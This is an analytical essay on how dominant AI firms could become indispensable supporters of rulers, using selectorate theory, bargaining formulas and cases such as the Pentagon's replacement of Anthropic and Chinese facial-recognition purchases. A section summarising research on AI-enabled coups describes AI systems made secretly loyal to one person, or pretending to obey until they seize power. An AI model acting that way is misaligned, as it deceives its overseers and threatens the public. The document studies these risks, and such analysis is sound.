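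The weakest part of the study is the first stage. Its predictors explain only 3 to 6 percent of the variation in leader changes, revolutions and coups, leaving aside fixed differences between countries. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say the theory predicts this, since a leader who can see a coup coming will try to prevent it. That is reasonable, but a poor model of coups would also predict them badly, so the weak fit is only weak evidence for the theory. The second stage then uses these uncertain estimates as a guide to what leaders believed. The results still held when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith redrew the risks many times from their estimated distributions, and when they used Polity scores instead of the new index.

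The word "purge", which the study uses for a fall in W, can also mislead, because the index records restrictions on parties, elections and succession, not the removal of particular supporters. Saddam Hussein's purge of 1979, for example, did not in itself change any of the index's four components. The evidence shows that leaders facing a coup tend to close their political systems, and the authors infer from this that the coalition shrinks.

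Leaders can also respond to unrest without widening the coalition. In earlier work, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith modelled leaders who restrict freedom of assembly and information so that rebels can't organise. Whether a leader does this or offers more public goods depends partly on where the government gets its revenue.

### Asking who the supporters are

Instead of inferring W from rules, Bormann and colleagues identify the supporters by ethnic group. Their W is the share of the population in groups represented in the government, and their S is everyone outside the groups that suffer political discrimination. This keeps W from exceeding S, but it assumes that ethnicity structures politics, and it has no way to include a company.

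In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 1,000 country experts on which social groups supported and opposed some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020. The experts chose from 14 groups, including the military, civil servants, urban workers and business elites. A group counted as a support group only if it backed the regime and its withdrawal would substantially increase the regime's chance of losing power.

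This definition is closer to what makes an AI firm important than anything in the V-Dem index, because it depends on what would happen if the supporter left. The categories are still too broad to pick out one firm. If business elites already support a regime, the list of groups stays the same when a dominant AI company joins them. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with ethnic groups, where a regime can lose most of its ethnic backers and still be coded the same way. The answer to a separate question, about the most important support group, might change if the firm became powerful enough to move business elites to the top.

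The experts also estimated the size of each regime's support coalition, in five bands from about 1 percent of the population or less to more than 30 percent. A statistical model converts their answers into scores from −3.9 to 2.9. Democracies average 1.4, dominant-party regimes 0.9, personal dictatorships 0.0, and military regimes and autocratic monarchies −0.3.

The low scores for juntas and monarchies fit selectorate theory. The score for dominant-party regimes fits less well, because the theory usually groups single-party states with juntas as systems with small coalitions, while the experts put them much nearer to democracies. This may be partly because Knutsen and colleagues measure support for a regime rather than for its leader. Millions of party members could help keep a regime in power while its leader answers to a few dozen of them.

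Regimes of the same type also vary widely. More than a tenth of military-regime observations score higher than the median dominant-party regime, and Nasser's Egypt scored about 1.3. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that using institutions as a stand-in for coalition size introduces considerable error. Their own method also has errors because experts disagree, for example splitting evenly over whether the military belonged to Saudi Arabia's support coalition in 1997.

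Researchers can use these data to test whether a broad coalition keeps a regime in power. Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026), in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival*, summarise a study which found that regimes with larger coalitions tended to survive longer, as did those with more diverse ones. Among coalitions of the same size, the predicted chance that a regime will break down in the next year falls from about 10 percent when one social group supports it to less than 4 percent when ten or more do.

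That could still be consistent with selectorate theory, in which a leader is safest with a small coalition and a large selectorate, because a democracy can replace its leader every few years and remain the same regime. A larger coalition reduced the risk of breakdown through popular uprisings but not through military coups or self-coups, in which a sitting leader seizes extra powers. Kiflemariam and Knutsen nevertheless list coups among the dangers of a narrow coalition, although their estimates for coalition size do not support this.

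### Many supporters or a few united ones

In selectorate theory, a larger coalition usually makes a leader work harder. But *Can't coalesce, can't constrain* (Kaire 2022) argues that a dictator who shares power with many people may be freer than one who shares it with few. Supporters can only restrain a dictator by acting together, and a large group with conflicting interests struggles to agree on when to challenge him or who should replace him. Weaker factions also have reason to fear that stronger ones will betray them once he is gone, so they may prefer to stay with him.

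Kaire's example is Mexico under the PRI. Reforms in 1977 and 1983 let in opposition parties and gave more power to local authorities. Miguel de la Madrid, president during the second reform, later recalled that his power kept growing as new political forces entered, because the party's old guard realised that they were not indispensable and that he had other options.

To test the argument, Kaire built a measure for 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017 that combines elite unity with the amount of power a dictator shares. The two parts are only weakly correlated (0.23), so neither is a good substitute for the other. The combined measure predicted governments' human rights records better than two existing measures that focus on power-sharing alone.

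This does not overturn the selectorate model, because Kaire counts separate interests, whereas W is the number of people in the coalition. A leader might have to pay a large coalition more to stop its members defecting one by one, and still have less to fear from them acting together. But a coalition's size is a poor guide to its power over the ruler unless we also know whether its members can act together. Several hundred officials would find that difficult, while an AI firm that did their work would have a single management and could threaten to withdraw all of that work at once.

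## How an AI firm becomes a supporter the ruler cannot replace

An AI firm can threaten to withdraw its systems from any customer. In selectorate theory, the threat makes the firm a member of the ruler's winning coalition only if carrying it out would help to remove her. A rough test of membership is whether a challenger would have a noticeably better chance of taking power if the firm changed sides. Knutsen and colleagues used a similar test to identify the social groups that support a regime, and applying it to a single company extends that use.

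Most companies that sell to governments would not count as members of the ruler's coalition, because the ruler could stay in power without them. A firm that translates documents for the foreign ministry is a contractor. If it cancels its contract, the diplomats wait longer for translations and the president stays in office. Donors can be harder to classify, because money sometimes keeps rulers in power. Someone who pays for a tenth of an election campaign that the ruler would have won anyway isn't a member of her coalition, but a donor probably is a member if he pays the presidential guard when nobody else will.

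A ruler's favours are also a poor guide to who belongs to the ruling coalition, because membership depends on what a supporter gives the ruler. She might give her brother-in-law's start-up a tax holiday and a government building even if his joining the opposition would not weaken her hold on power.

An AI firm would become a supporter the ruler cannot replace if its systems scheduled the police patrols, searched the army's messages for signs of a plot and paid the soldiers, and the ruler had no other way to get those jobs done. If the firm switched the systems off during a coup, that could decide who won.

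To pass this test, a firm has to be able to deny its work to the ruler and supply it to somebody else. An electricity company is unlikely to pass, even though few rulers would last long without power. A blackout also hurts the challenger's supporters, and a government can usually take over the power stations and run them with the same engineers. Whether an AI firm passes depends partly on where the AI runs. A government with a working copy on its own computers can keep using it after the firm leaves, so the firm can withhold only repairs and newer versions, which would hurt the ruler much more slowly.

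### What each side can offer

A firm can help a ruler mainly by doing work for her, such as reading intercepted messages, planning supply routes or finding unpaid tax. It can also give her money and information about its users, and refuse to serve her rivals. That refusal might matter as much to her as the work, because a challenger who can't get comparable systems may be unable to govern even if he wins.

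The ruler can reward the firm with private goods that suit a company. She can award it contracts without competition or give it priority for scarce chips. She can give it land for data centres and a quick connection to the electricity grid, while its rivals might wait years for theirs. She can also exempt it from laws on privacy, copyright or liability, at almost no cost to the treasury.

An AI contract, like a defence contract, can provide both public and private goods. Suppose a government pays $100 million for an AI system that shortens hospital waiting lists, when it would have paid $60 million for the same system through open bidding. The shorter waiting lists are a public good, and the extra $40 million is a private good for the firm. Anyone looking for signs that a ruler is buying a firm's support therefore needs to know how the government awarded the contract and what the alternatives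 cost, as well as the total price.

A legal exemption that protects every AI developer from a certain kind of lawsuit also helps the firm's competitors. But if the exemption covers only developers above a certain size, and the firm is the only one that big, it is a private good however it is worded.

### The price of a firm with no rival

The 2002 model's survival condition can give a rough estimate of what the ruler must provide to keep such a firm's support. The illustration below changes only the retention chance, q.

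Let g be what the ruler gives the firm each round and c the challenger's best one-off offer to it, with δ discounting later rewards as before. Staying loyal is worth g / (1 − δ). If the firm defects, it gets c at once and then has a chance q of receiving g in every later round, which is worth c + δqg / (1 − δ). The two are equal when

g = (1 − δ)c / (1 − δq)

For an ordinary officer, q is W/S, and the formula matches the simplified one for a leader who hands out only private goods. When δ is 0.9, c is 100 and q is 0.01, the officer costs the ruler 10.1 a round.

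A firm that every possible ruler needs has a q of 1. The two (1 − δ) terms then cancel, so g equals c and the ruler must pay the firm 100. The firm will have the same income under either ruler, so the challenger's payment is pure gain. The sitting ruler has to match that payment in every round, and the loyalty norm does not lower the firm's price.

Suppose there are k equally good suppliers and a new ruler needs only one, which he picks at random. Each supplier's q is then 1/k. The table gives the price for several cases. In the last column, the challenger offers the firm 910 instead of 100, for reasons explained below.

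| Suppliers open to a new ruler | Retention chance (q) | Firm's price if c = 100 | Firm's price if c = 910 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 100 | 910 |
| One far ahead of the rest | 0.9 | 52.6 | 479 |
| Two equals | 0.5 | 18.2 | 165 |
| Three equals | 0.33 | 14.3 | 130 |
| Ten equals | 0.1 | 11.0 | 100 |

Almost all of the saving comes from the second supplier, which cuts the price by more than four fifths. Going from three suppliers to ten saves very little. The price also falls sharply as q drops just below 1. A firm with a one-in-ten chance of being dropped costs only about half as much as one that nobody can drop, so even an inferior alternative is worth a lot to the ruler if a successor might really use it.

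These figures rest on several assumptions, some of them doubtful:

- The firm is sure of its place with the current ruler.
- If a new ruler drops the firm, it gets nothing more from the government, and its business with other customers is the same whoever rules.
- The suppliers do not collude, and replacing one with another is instant and free.
- The ruler makes the offers, and the firm can only accept or defect.
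- A challenger exists who wants the firm and can pay it. If nobody else could use the firm's support, c would be zero and so would its price, however much the ruler needed it.

The second assumption probably overstates the effect of competition, because a large AI firm has other customers, so being dropped hurts it less than it hurts an officer. The last assumption matters most in a secure dictatorship, where an indispensable firm might still get a good price by threatening to stop work. The formula doesn't cover that kind of bargaining.

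The value of c is also a problem. Setting it at 100 assumes that the challenger divides a budget of 1,000 equally among ten supporters, as in the 2002 model, but a real challenger need not do that. If he can recruit nine other people for 10 each, he can offer the firm the remaining 910. If the firm is the sole supplier, the ruler then has to pay it 910 as well. She pays the other nine members of her coalition about 90 in total, which uses up the whole budget, whereas she kept 899 with ten ordinary supporters.

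With two equal suppliers she would pay the firm 165 and keep about 745. (If the challenger can single out an officer in the same way, the officers' prices rise as well, to about 92 each. The ruler could not then afford nine officers and a sole supplier, and the model would have no stable answer.)

### A council of five

Cooperative game theory, the study of how people divide what they gain by working together, provides a way to check this result without modelling challengers or rounds, or choosing a value for δ.

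Suppose five people share power in a junta, and any three of them can govern. In 1954, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised an index that measures each member's power. If the members enter a room one at a time, the pivotal member is the one whose arrival first makes the group in the room able to govern. A member's index is the share of all possible orders of arrival in which he is pivotal. In this junta, the third person to arrive is always pivotal. Each member comes third in 24 of the 120 possible orders, so each has an index of 0.2.

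Now suppose that one of the five is an AI firm and that no three can govern unless the firm is among them. If the firm arrives first or second, the third member to arrive is still pivotal. If it arrives third, fourth or fifth, no group can govern until it arrives, so the firm is pivotal. That happens in 72 of the 120 orders, which gives the firm an index of 0.6. The other four share the remaining 48 orders and have 0.1 each, so the firm is six times as likely as any other member to be pivotal, even though it still has only one of the five seats.

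The index measures how often a member is decisive, not how much the member is paid. For payment, economists often look at the core, the set of divisions that no group able to govern could improve on for all its members by breaking away. Suppose the junta has 100 to divide. The firm and any two officers can govern, so those three must already receive the whole 100 between them, or they would break away and take it. That leaves nothing for the other two officers. The same argument applies whichever two officers are left out, so in the core every officer gets nothing and the firm gets everything.

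Suppose the firm has 80 out of 100 and the four officers have 5 each. The firm can offer two of them 6 each and keep 88. The other two can respond by offering to work for 4 each. The officers keep undercutting each other because none of them can govern without the firm.

A single equal rival removes most of the firm's advantage, as in the formula. Suppose a second AI firm replaces one of the officers, and any three members can govern as long as at least one of them is a firm. Each firm now has an index of 0.25 and each officer about 0.17. The core is empty, meaning that some group can overturn any division the five agree on, because no single member is needed in every governing group.

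Because the firm needs two of the four officers, they would also have a veto if all four refused to make separate deals. The core would then allow any split between the firm and the officers as a group. But any two officers could betray the others for a little more money. Kaire's argument that divided elites struggle to restrain a dictator would apply to a dominant firm too.

The core predicts that the supplier takes everything, but no real supplier is likely to do so. The core leaves out the cost of bargaining, the law and the possibility that somebody seizes the firm. Still, under both the formula and the core, a supplier's power depends far more on whether it has a usable rival than on how much work it does.

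### SpaceX keeps its contracts

Governments sometimes check whether they could manage without a supplier. In 2025 President Trump fell out in public with Elon Musk, who owns the rocket and satellite company SpaceX and had been one of Trump's largest campaign donors. Musk attacked Trump over his main budget bill, and Trump suggested cancelling the contracts and subsidies of Musk's companies.

A review of the SpaceX contracts began within days, according to Firstpost's *Trump explored ways to cut contracts with Elon Musk's SpaceX after fallout* (2025), which relies on *Wall Street Journal* reporting. Josh Gruenbaum of the General Services Administration, which manages much federal purchasing, led the review. The Defense Department, NASA and about half a dozen other agencies had to list all their current SpaceX agreements in a spreadsheet and say whether a competitor could do the work in each.

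The government apparently could not cancel most of its SpaceX contracts. SpaceX launched satellites and provided communications for the armed forces, NASA and the intelligence agencies, which could not interrupt that work, and few other companies could do it on the same scale. Firstpost puts the company's current government contracts at about $18 billion and reports that the government could not cancel them. Semafor's *SpaceX keeps NASA key contracts following Trump spat* (2025), which summarizes the same *Journal* story, reports more cautiously that officials found most of the contracts too important to cut.

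Answering the question about competitors comes close to estimating q. Any later president would need satellites in orbit as much as Trump did, so SpaceX could expect to keep most of its work whoever held office. Its owner could therefore quarrel with the president at far less risk than an ordinary supporter who depends on the leader's favour.

But SpaceX does badly on the membership test. Musk had turned openly against Trump, and Firstpost also reports that he launched his own political party. Trump stayed in office, and SpaceX kept its contracts. The president could do without Musk's support even though the government could not replace his company. The review covered only whether the government could replace SpaceX, not whether Trump would fall if the company withdrew. SpaceX did not withdraw, so there is no direct evidence of what would have happened.

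### The Pentagon replaces Anthropic

Anthropic fared differently when it fell out with the Pentagon a year later. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its AI model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

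That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In February 2026 an official said the government might end the partnership but would first need "an orderly replacement", as Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", but told him that the Pentagon had many other vendors and that they "would never hold any veto power" over it. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the government or anyone affiliated with the Pentagon. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without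 the restrictions.

The second threat made sense only if the Pentagon needed Claude, which contradicted the premise of the first. The court later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, writing "We don't need it, we don't want it", but he allowed six months to phase it out, according to WBHM's *President Trump bans Anthropic from use in government systems*. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyers pointed out the oddity that the Pentagon was banning other contractors from using Claude while requiring Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months.

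The Pentagon could not replace Claude immediately. On 6 March its chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that, eleven days later, another official said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the tools that American forces were using in operations in Iran. Smaller suppliers soon benefited, and by April generals were calling AI start-ups in the defence industry, according to Stone's *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (2026).

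In June Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said the move was about two-thirds complete, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The 180 days ran out on 2 September. On 10 September Michael told reporters that the move was about 90 percent complete and would be finished by the end of the month (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). All the work on Maven, a military system built by Palantir, had moved months earlier. OpenAI, Google and xAI supplied the replacements.

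Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memorandum that justified excluding it, so he had reason to describe the move as a success. It isn't clear what the 90 percent is a percentage of. He also said that users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok far faster than both. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. That comparison is weak evidence about the models themselves, because the government platform did not let the official build AI agents or connect them to email.

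### Two rulings on two designations

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company challenged each designation in a separate court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's criticism of the government. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to military contractors. The Pentagon did not have to take Claude back and could still choose another vendor. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

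On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic by two votes to one in case No. 26-1049. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that the company's restrictions could endanger military operations, for example if "overly constrained AI models" shut down unexpectedly. The ruling allowed the Pentagon to continue removing Claude and bar its use in defence work, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

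On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Clearinghouse still listed it as ongoing in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Both rulings left the Pentagon free to replace Anthropic with another supplier, but they differed on what else the government could take away. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, while Anthropic says the designation that the appeals court upheld has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Permission to keep dealing with the government's other suppliers may therefore be a more valuable private good than the government's own contract.

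### Replaceable by when?

Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". Anthropic was therefore the only supplier for at least some of this work, but it was not a dominant AI firm in this report's sense, because other companies had models that the Pentagon considered good enough. In the formula, k is the number of suppliers a ruler could turn to, including those she isn't using. In exchange for supplying Claude, Anthropic required a limit on what the government could do with it, and the government preferred the difficulty of switching suppliers to accepting that limit.

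The dispute doesn't make Anthropic a former member of Trump's coalition. No challenger was bidding for its support, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. There is also little sign that the whole administration agreed to exclude the company. The Pentagon had to reaffirm its blacklist in September after comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*), and Judge Lin found that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos. An American president's coalition consists mainly of voters, so losing a supplier would threaten him only if he lost enough of their votes as a result.

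Anthropic also may not have been able to switch Claude off. Lin found that Anthropic had no backdoor into models running on national security systems, could not see directly how the Pentagon used them and could enforce its restrictions only through the contract. The appeals court's majority was more worried about a sudden shutdown. If Lin was right, Anthropic could have withheld new versions and support, but it could not have stopped the systems in the middle of a crisis.

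The formula treats replacement as instant, but the Pentagon needed more than six months to switch suppliers, even with several strong alternatives and plenty of money. If the formula instead requires a new ruler to keep the firm for one full round before replacing it, the firm's price with two equal suppliers rises only from 18.2 to 19.8. Slow replacement therefore gives the firm little extra bargaining power over many years. But the delay matters for a ruler who faces a more sudden threat than an election.

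A coup can be over in a day. If a ruler's police and army depended on one firm's systems, and the firm could switch those systems off, a competitor that needed six months to take over would not help her. A firm that is easy to replace over the life of a government might therefore still decide whether a coup succeeds.

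## When AI replaces soldiers, officials and taxpayers

A ruler might accept that risk if the firm's systems freed her from depending on hundreds of other people. Autocrats need capable generals and police chiefs, but a capable general is also well placed to overthrow them. Autocrats have often preferred mediocre people they trust, and their governments work badly as a result. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an article Gunitsky wrote with Bruce Schneier, which argues that autocrats can use AI to address this problem by watching their subordinates more closely or replacing them.

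Closer surveillance does not reduce W, the size of the winning coalition. If the palace monitors a colonel's phone, he still commands his regiment and the ruler still needs him, though he may accept smaller rewards because plotting has become more dangerous. Replacing him with AI can shrink the coalition, depending on what the ruler needed him for.

### What rulers need people for

Soldiers have power over a ruler because they can refuse to shoot, or fight for someone else. Drones already do some of their work, but no government has yet put down an uprising with machines alone.

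Surveillance used to take large numbers of informants, listeners and clerks, any of whom could warn a suspect or lose a file. According to *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), AI has sharply reduced the cost and labour of watching a population. The Peace Research Institute Oslo's *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* cites Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities combine biometric data, phone tracking and AI risk scores to monitor the Uyghur population.

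Officials who dislike an order can delay it, leak it or refuse to carry it out. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, expects autocrats to use AI surveillance to find and remove officials who do this, unless democracies change their laws. If an AI system processed permits or tax returns itself, officials would no longer be able to delay them.

Taxpayers have less power over the ruler than soldiers and officials do, since few of them could bring her down by working less. But she needs the taxes they pay on their earnings, and people who can't travel, study or read the news tend to earn less.

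AI has gone furthest in replacing people whose jobs consist of handling information. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) points out that a ruler who can see everything still needs people to enforce her orders, and they can shirk, disobey or defect. After the protests that began in 2022, for example, Iran's government installed AI street cameras to detect women breaking the dress code, but millions of people still demonstrated in all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime could not do without supporters who were prepared to shoot. It survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and it may have killed more than 30,000 people, according to *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026).

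### When a replaced person stops counting

Suppose a ruler has 100 essential supporters, 40 of whom are officers who control the roads into the capital. She installs an AI system that can control those roads with cameras, barriers and armed drones.

An officer stops counting towards W only when neither his leaving nor his joining a challenger would help to remove the ruler. W therefore does not fall to 60 just because the system works. If the officers repair the drones, they can still stop the work by walking out. If they keep their weapons and their men, a challenger will still want them, even though the ruler no longer needs them.

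Somebody also has to run the new system. If any of five technicians could shut it down, the ruler needs the support of all five, which brings the number of people she depends on to 65. She needs a firm's support if it could shut the system down from abroad.

Shrinking the coalition from 100 members to 60 is itself dangerous. A leader who wants a smaller coalition does best to act without warning, but no army can install a system like this overnight. The 40 officers would have months to notice, and each would have a reason to join a challenger while he still controlled a road. The other 60 might welcome the change, or they might fear that the machines would replace them next.

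In the 2002 model, the leader and the challenger always need the same number of supporters, but AI could change that. If AI cuts the number a ruler needs from 100 to 60 and obeys whoever is in power, a challenger also needs only 60, and a plot among 60 people is easier to keep secret than a plot among 100. If the AI obeys only the present ruler, a challenger has to defeat it and may need far more supporters than the ruler does.

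The argument so far applies where W depends on whose work or taxes a leader needs. Where the law sets W, as in an election, AI does not change it directly. A president who needs ten million votes still needs them after AI has taken over the voters' jobs. But the law holds only as long as enough people enforce it. Officials have to count the votes honestly, and soldiers have to refuse orders to close polling stations. AI could replace these officials and soldiers, and the president might then be able to ignore the voters.

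von Knebel thinks that democracies face a greater threat from the large-scale automation of labour, and from rising inequality, than from automated armies and cheaper repression, which he treats as contributing causes.

### Coups with hardly any human supporters

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar take the idea of substitution furthest in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They focus on AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as planning, weapons design and cyber-attacks, and that can control robots good enough to replace soldiers. They stress that such AI is well beyond what existed in 2025.

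The argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on other people, which spreads power through a society. Sufficiently advanced AI could do those people's work and, unlike them, could be loyal to a single person. A leader with such systems could seize power without winning over the generals, break a strike by having AI do the strikers' jobs, and eventually replace even the allies who had helped her. In selectorate terms, the winning coalition (W) would shrink to the ruler and whoever could interfere with the AI.

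This could begin without anybody planning a coup. In one scenario, a government buys military robots in a hurry during a confrontation with a rival power. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, but don't make clear which comes first. As a result, the robots carry out some of the head of state's illegal orders.

A leader might not have to replace the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as contests over expectations. Soldiers want to be on the winning side and don't want to kill each other, so plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. Davidson thinks control of a tenth of an automated army could be enough if the other nine tenths did nothing. The selectorate model can't represent this case because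 it assumes that everyone chooses a side.

Human cooperation also matters after a coup. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. He suggests that such a government could use good enough AI to replace the people who refused to cooperate.

*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) objects that machine loyalty is not real loyalty, because AI agents have none of the feelings through which rulers motivate and punish people. It predicts that these agents will develop in ways no regime can foresee or control, and that automation will leave autocrats with many redundant and angry citizens.

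A ruler who wants only obedience could still lose control of an AI, even if it has no feelings and doesn't ask for a house or a pension. A fault in one AI model could affect every copy of it, whereas officers rarely all change sides at once. Gunitsky recalls a story by Stanisław Lem in which a king merges with his capital so that nobody is left to betray him, and then his own dreams start to conspire against him. Still, a ruler's mistake about her AI wouldn't necessarily protect anybody else. Forethought's report concludes that a coup using AI systems that only pretend to obey might well succeed until the systems took power for themselves.

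Developers can also build military AI that refuses to take part in a coup. Davidson and his co-authors recommend this, and they want governments to buy such systems from several suppliers and prevent any one person from directing enough of them to seize power. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections. Davidson says in the interview that current American law might allow military robots to be programmed simply to follow the president's instructions.

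A ruler who relies on AI systems also depends on whoever builds them. The report mainly considers the danger that the head of an AI company might make the systems secretly loyal to himself, which in selectorate terms would make him a challenger. But a company with no such ambition could still become a supporter that is very expensive to keep.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

There is some statistical evidence on AI and political control, but it concerns a much narrower technology. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied purchases of facial recognition by Chinese police forces and other security agencies. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020. Among nearly three million government contracts, they found 28,023 that security agencies had awarded to facial-recognition companies. One police department in Heilongjiang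 province had ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest in a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) led local security agencies to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because the police buy AI where they expect trouble. To deal with this, Beraja and colleagues used thunder, rain and air pressure, which helped to predict where unrest would occur on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They found that the same weather had less effect in places where the security agencies already owned more AI. A stock of AI one standard deviation larger cut the effect by about a quarter, and by about half when they measured AI and surveillance cameras jointly. AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals and schools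 made no clear difference, which suggests that the police systems were responsible rather than a general enthusiasm for technology.

The estimate of a quarter is only borderline significant in two of the four versions of the analysis. Unlike the weather, the stock of AI is also not random, so well-run police forces might both buy more AI and handle protests better. The researchers checked several such explanations, including past unrest and local politicians' career prospects, and found little support for them.

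Police departments that bought AI hired significantly fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits took desk jobs instead of patrol jobs. This does not show that W fell, because the leadership in Beijing can survive the loss of any particular patrol officer. Fewer protests reduce the danger from people outside the coalition but do not make the coalition smaller. Beraja and colleagues also say that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI.

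Two years after its first contract from a security agency in an area of recent unrest, a supplier had produced about 49 percent more software, and its chance of starting to export had tripled. But 1,095 companies won at least one security contract, so there is no sign that the authorities depended on any one of them.

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI can identify people the police already know about, but doubt that it can pick out unknown opponents. If ten people in a million are real threats and a system is 99 percent accurate, it will probably find all ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police must then either make enemies by pursuing everyone on the list or waste the money they spent on the system by ignoring it.

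They say that no amount of processing power can change this. That seems too strong, because a system that was 99.99 percent accurate would flag only about 100 innocent people, and the police could investigate every case. They are more convincing when they argue that people change their behaviour once they know what a system looks for, and that local officials have reasons to falsify the data or misuse the system. In 2022 officials in Henan reportedly turned the Covid health codes of bank customers red to stop them travelling to a protest. The system was automated, but the central government still depended on the people who operated it.

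### Does the firm inherit the army's power?

Long before AI, rulers tried to depend less on one group by depending more on another. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Fate of Dictators* (Svolik 2012) describes what happens when they turn to the army. Police and secret services can handle everyday repression, but only the army can put down tens of thousands of protesters, and the resources that allow it to do so also allow it to overthrow the dictator. Soldiers can therefore demand more than they need for the job. Roman emperors paid their guards large bonuses, and Svolik suggests that the companies run by the Egyptian and Syrian armies may be the modern equivalent.

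Some dictators avoid this by keeping the army weak. Tunisia's presidents Habib Bourguiba and Zine El Abidine Ben Ali kept theirs small, badly equipped and out of politics. The army never became a threat to them, but when protests overwhelmed the police in the uprising that began in 2010, its chief of staff refused to help and Ben Ali fled the country.

A dictator who faces an enormous threat from the population has to give the army whatever it wants. Cuba was in this position in 1936, when President Miguel Mariano Gómez vetoed a bill that gave the army a larger role in rural schools. The army's chief of staff, Fulgencio Batista, asked Congress to impeach Gómez, and Congress obeyed.

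Coups are most likely between these extremes, because neither side knows how far it can push the other. The army hints that it might intervene, the government tests whether the threat is serious, and sometimes one of them misjudges. Svolik (2013) reports in *Contracting on Violence* that data on military interventions support this prediction.

An AI firm that did the army's work would gain some of the army's bargaining power and, like the soldiers, could ask for more than the work was worth. *Preventive Repression* (2018) models a similar problem with secret police, who can use political influence to take a larger share of what the ruler gains from power. A president could also inherit a dependence on the firm from her predecessor, as Hosni Mubarak and Bashar al-Assad inherited armies that were already indispensable.

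A ruler should have less to fear from the firm's threats than from a general's. An army can take power itself, while a firm can usually only stop work or help a rival, unless its systems secretly obey it. The ruler can also send soldiers to the firm's offices, as long as she has soldiers who don't depend on its systems.

Bahrain in 2011 may be a closer comparison. According to Svolik, 1,200 Saudi troops saved the monarchy during the uprising there. The king needed less support from his own people, but only because he had Saudi Arabia's. A ruler who replaced her officers with a foreign company's AI would be in a similar position.

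### The cost of a smaller coalition

The simplified formula for a leader who hands out only private goods shows roughly whether the exchange would save the ruler money. As before, the budget is 1,000, the selectorate is 1,000 and δ is 0.9. With 100 supporters she has to spend 100 / (1 − 0.09), or 109.9. With 60 she has to spend 100 / (1 − 0.054), or 105.7. Removing 40 percent of her coalition saves her less than 4 percent, because each remaining supporter now gets 1.76 instead of 1.10.

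Suppose one of the 60 supporters is an AI firm that no ruler can do without. If a challenger divides his budget equally, he can offer the firm 1,000 / 60, or 16.7. The ruler has to match that in every round, because the firm has nothing to lose by changing sides. The other 59 supporters still cost 103.9 together, so the total is 120.6, more than she paid before she replaced anybody.

| Coalition | Firm's price | Ruler's total bill |
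|---|---|---|
| 100 people | None | 109.9 |
| 60 people | None | 105.7 |
| 59 people and a sole supplier | 16.7 | 120.6 |
| 59 people and one of two equal suppliers | 3.0 | 107.0 |
| 59 people and one of ten equal suppliers | 1.8 | 105.8 |

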